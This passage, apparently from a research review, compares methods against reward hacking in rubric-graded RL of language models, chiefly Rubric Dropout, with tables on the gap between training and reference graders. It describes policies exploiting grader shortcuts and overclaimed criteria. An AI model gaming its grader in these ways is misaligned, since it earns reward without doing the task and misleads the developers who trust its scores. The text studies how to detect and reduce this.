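Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step. The name comes from dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network does not rely on any one of them. If the policy finds a shortcut to satisfying one criterion, it earns reward for that shortcut only at steps that include that criterion.

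The method scores all responses in a group on the same reduced rubric, which always keeps at least three criteria. The grader still judges every criterion in the full rubric in one call, and the training code then drops some of the verdicts, so the method needs no extra calls.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies a response's average advantage by $1-f$. It also adds variance:

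$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single 4-point criterion and the other through four 1-point criteria. If $f$ is 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore reinforces broad improvements more steadily than gains on one criterion. The researchers offer this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

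The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest policy's medical answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for them rose to 72%.

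The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The *gap* is the training grader's score minus the reference grader's, in percentage points. *Overclaimed* criteria are those that the training grader passes but the reference grader rejects.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: reference score | Gap | Overclaimed | Science: reference score | Gap | Overclaimed |
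|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The best medical checkpoint scored 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% with none dropped. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the runs without dropout at their peaks would have given better policies than training with dropout to step 600. But finding the peak requires a reference grader, and Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

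The evidence is weaker for the smaller policies. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Two runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the single run without dropout scored 23.2%. Dropout therefore appears to gain either 3 points or nothing, depending on the run. Most of the reported gains in medicine are smaller than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, but the science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are harder to attribute to chance.

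If several criteria ask for nearly the same thing, dropping one may leave another that rewards the same shortcut. When the code drops each criterion with probability one half, three near-copies all disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting that was run twice, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

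Putting more weight on informative criteria did not have the same effect. A version of POW3R, a method that favours criteria on which the responses in a group differ most, had a medical score of 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. In a separate study, Focal Reward, which gives more weight to criteria that the policy still meets poorly, improved benchmark scores. The two methods use different rules and were tested differently, so the results do not show that reweighting is generally harmful, but they do suggest caution about concentrating reward on a few criteria that the grader may misjudge.

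Dropout also conflicts with strict priorities. Suppose the training code drops two of the five warfarin criteria at each step. The bleeding warning then doesn't affect the score in 40% of steps, and in those steps answer C, which omits the warning, ties with or beats answer A. The researchers suggest that a future version could exempt criteria that must always count.

### Costs and evidence

These methods shift work to different stages of training.

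| Remedy | Main fault addressed | Work before training | Work during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3's checks | wrong verdicts | stronger models grade responses to about 18,000 questions | one grading pass, then simple programs |
| Splitting and filtering | broad or missing criteria | eight sample responses per prompt and repeated rewriting | about 20 criteria to grade instead of 7 |
| RubricArmor | vague or missing criteria | up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt | almost unchanged |
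| Rubric Dropout | reliance on single criteria | none, or one grouping step for block dropout | no extra grader calls |

A successful round of RubricArmor takes at least six model calls: one each for the attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer, and two for the grader. Seven such rounds would take 42 calls for one prompt, though the process stops early for more than half of the prompts. In the researchers' training runs, the grader scored 24 responses per prompt, eight in each of three passes through the data. Preparing a rubric can therefore take about as much computation as using it, but a developer can reuse the rubric in later runs.

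None of the four remedies needs new human labels for each prompt, but RLR3 relies on existing datasets with known answers. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, one researcher inspected and revised all 169 lists of permitted claims by hand.

RLR3's checks don't address missing criteria. Improving the rubric can reduce both missing criteria and incorrect verdicts. RubricArmor writes the relevant facts into each criterion, so the grader relies less on its own knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 63.4% to 71.5%. Dropout can weaken the incentive to exploit either fault, although it doesn't add criteria or correct verdicts.

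The main evidence that policies trained with better rubrics or with dropout improved comes from language-model graders. Even on HealthBench, models decided whether answers met the physicians' criteria. The test of RLR3 is more reliable because many of its benchmark questions have fixed answers that a program can check, though GPT-4o-mini judged the open-ended ones. The human preferences used by Shen and colleagues are evidence that their rubrics work for choosing between existing responses, but not that the policies they trained are good.

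RLR3's audit came closest to testing partly successful outputs, because answers without a final result could contain much of the right reasoning and plausible wrong answers could still meet some criteria. But the audit measured undeserved credit, not whether the grader gave incomplete work the right intermediate score. RubricArmor tests answers that wrongly earn full marks, and Rubric Dropout uses only yes-or-no verdicts. None of these experiments compared the grader's partial marks with those of human experts before and after the remedy. Researchers have made that comparison for olympiad proofs, where the remedy was giving graders a marking scheme.
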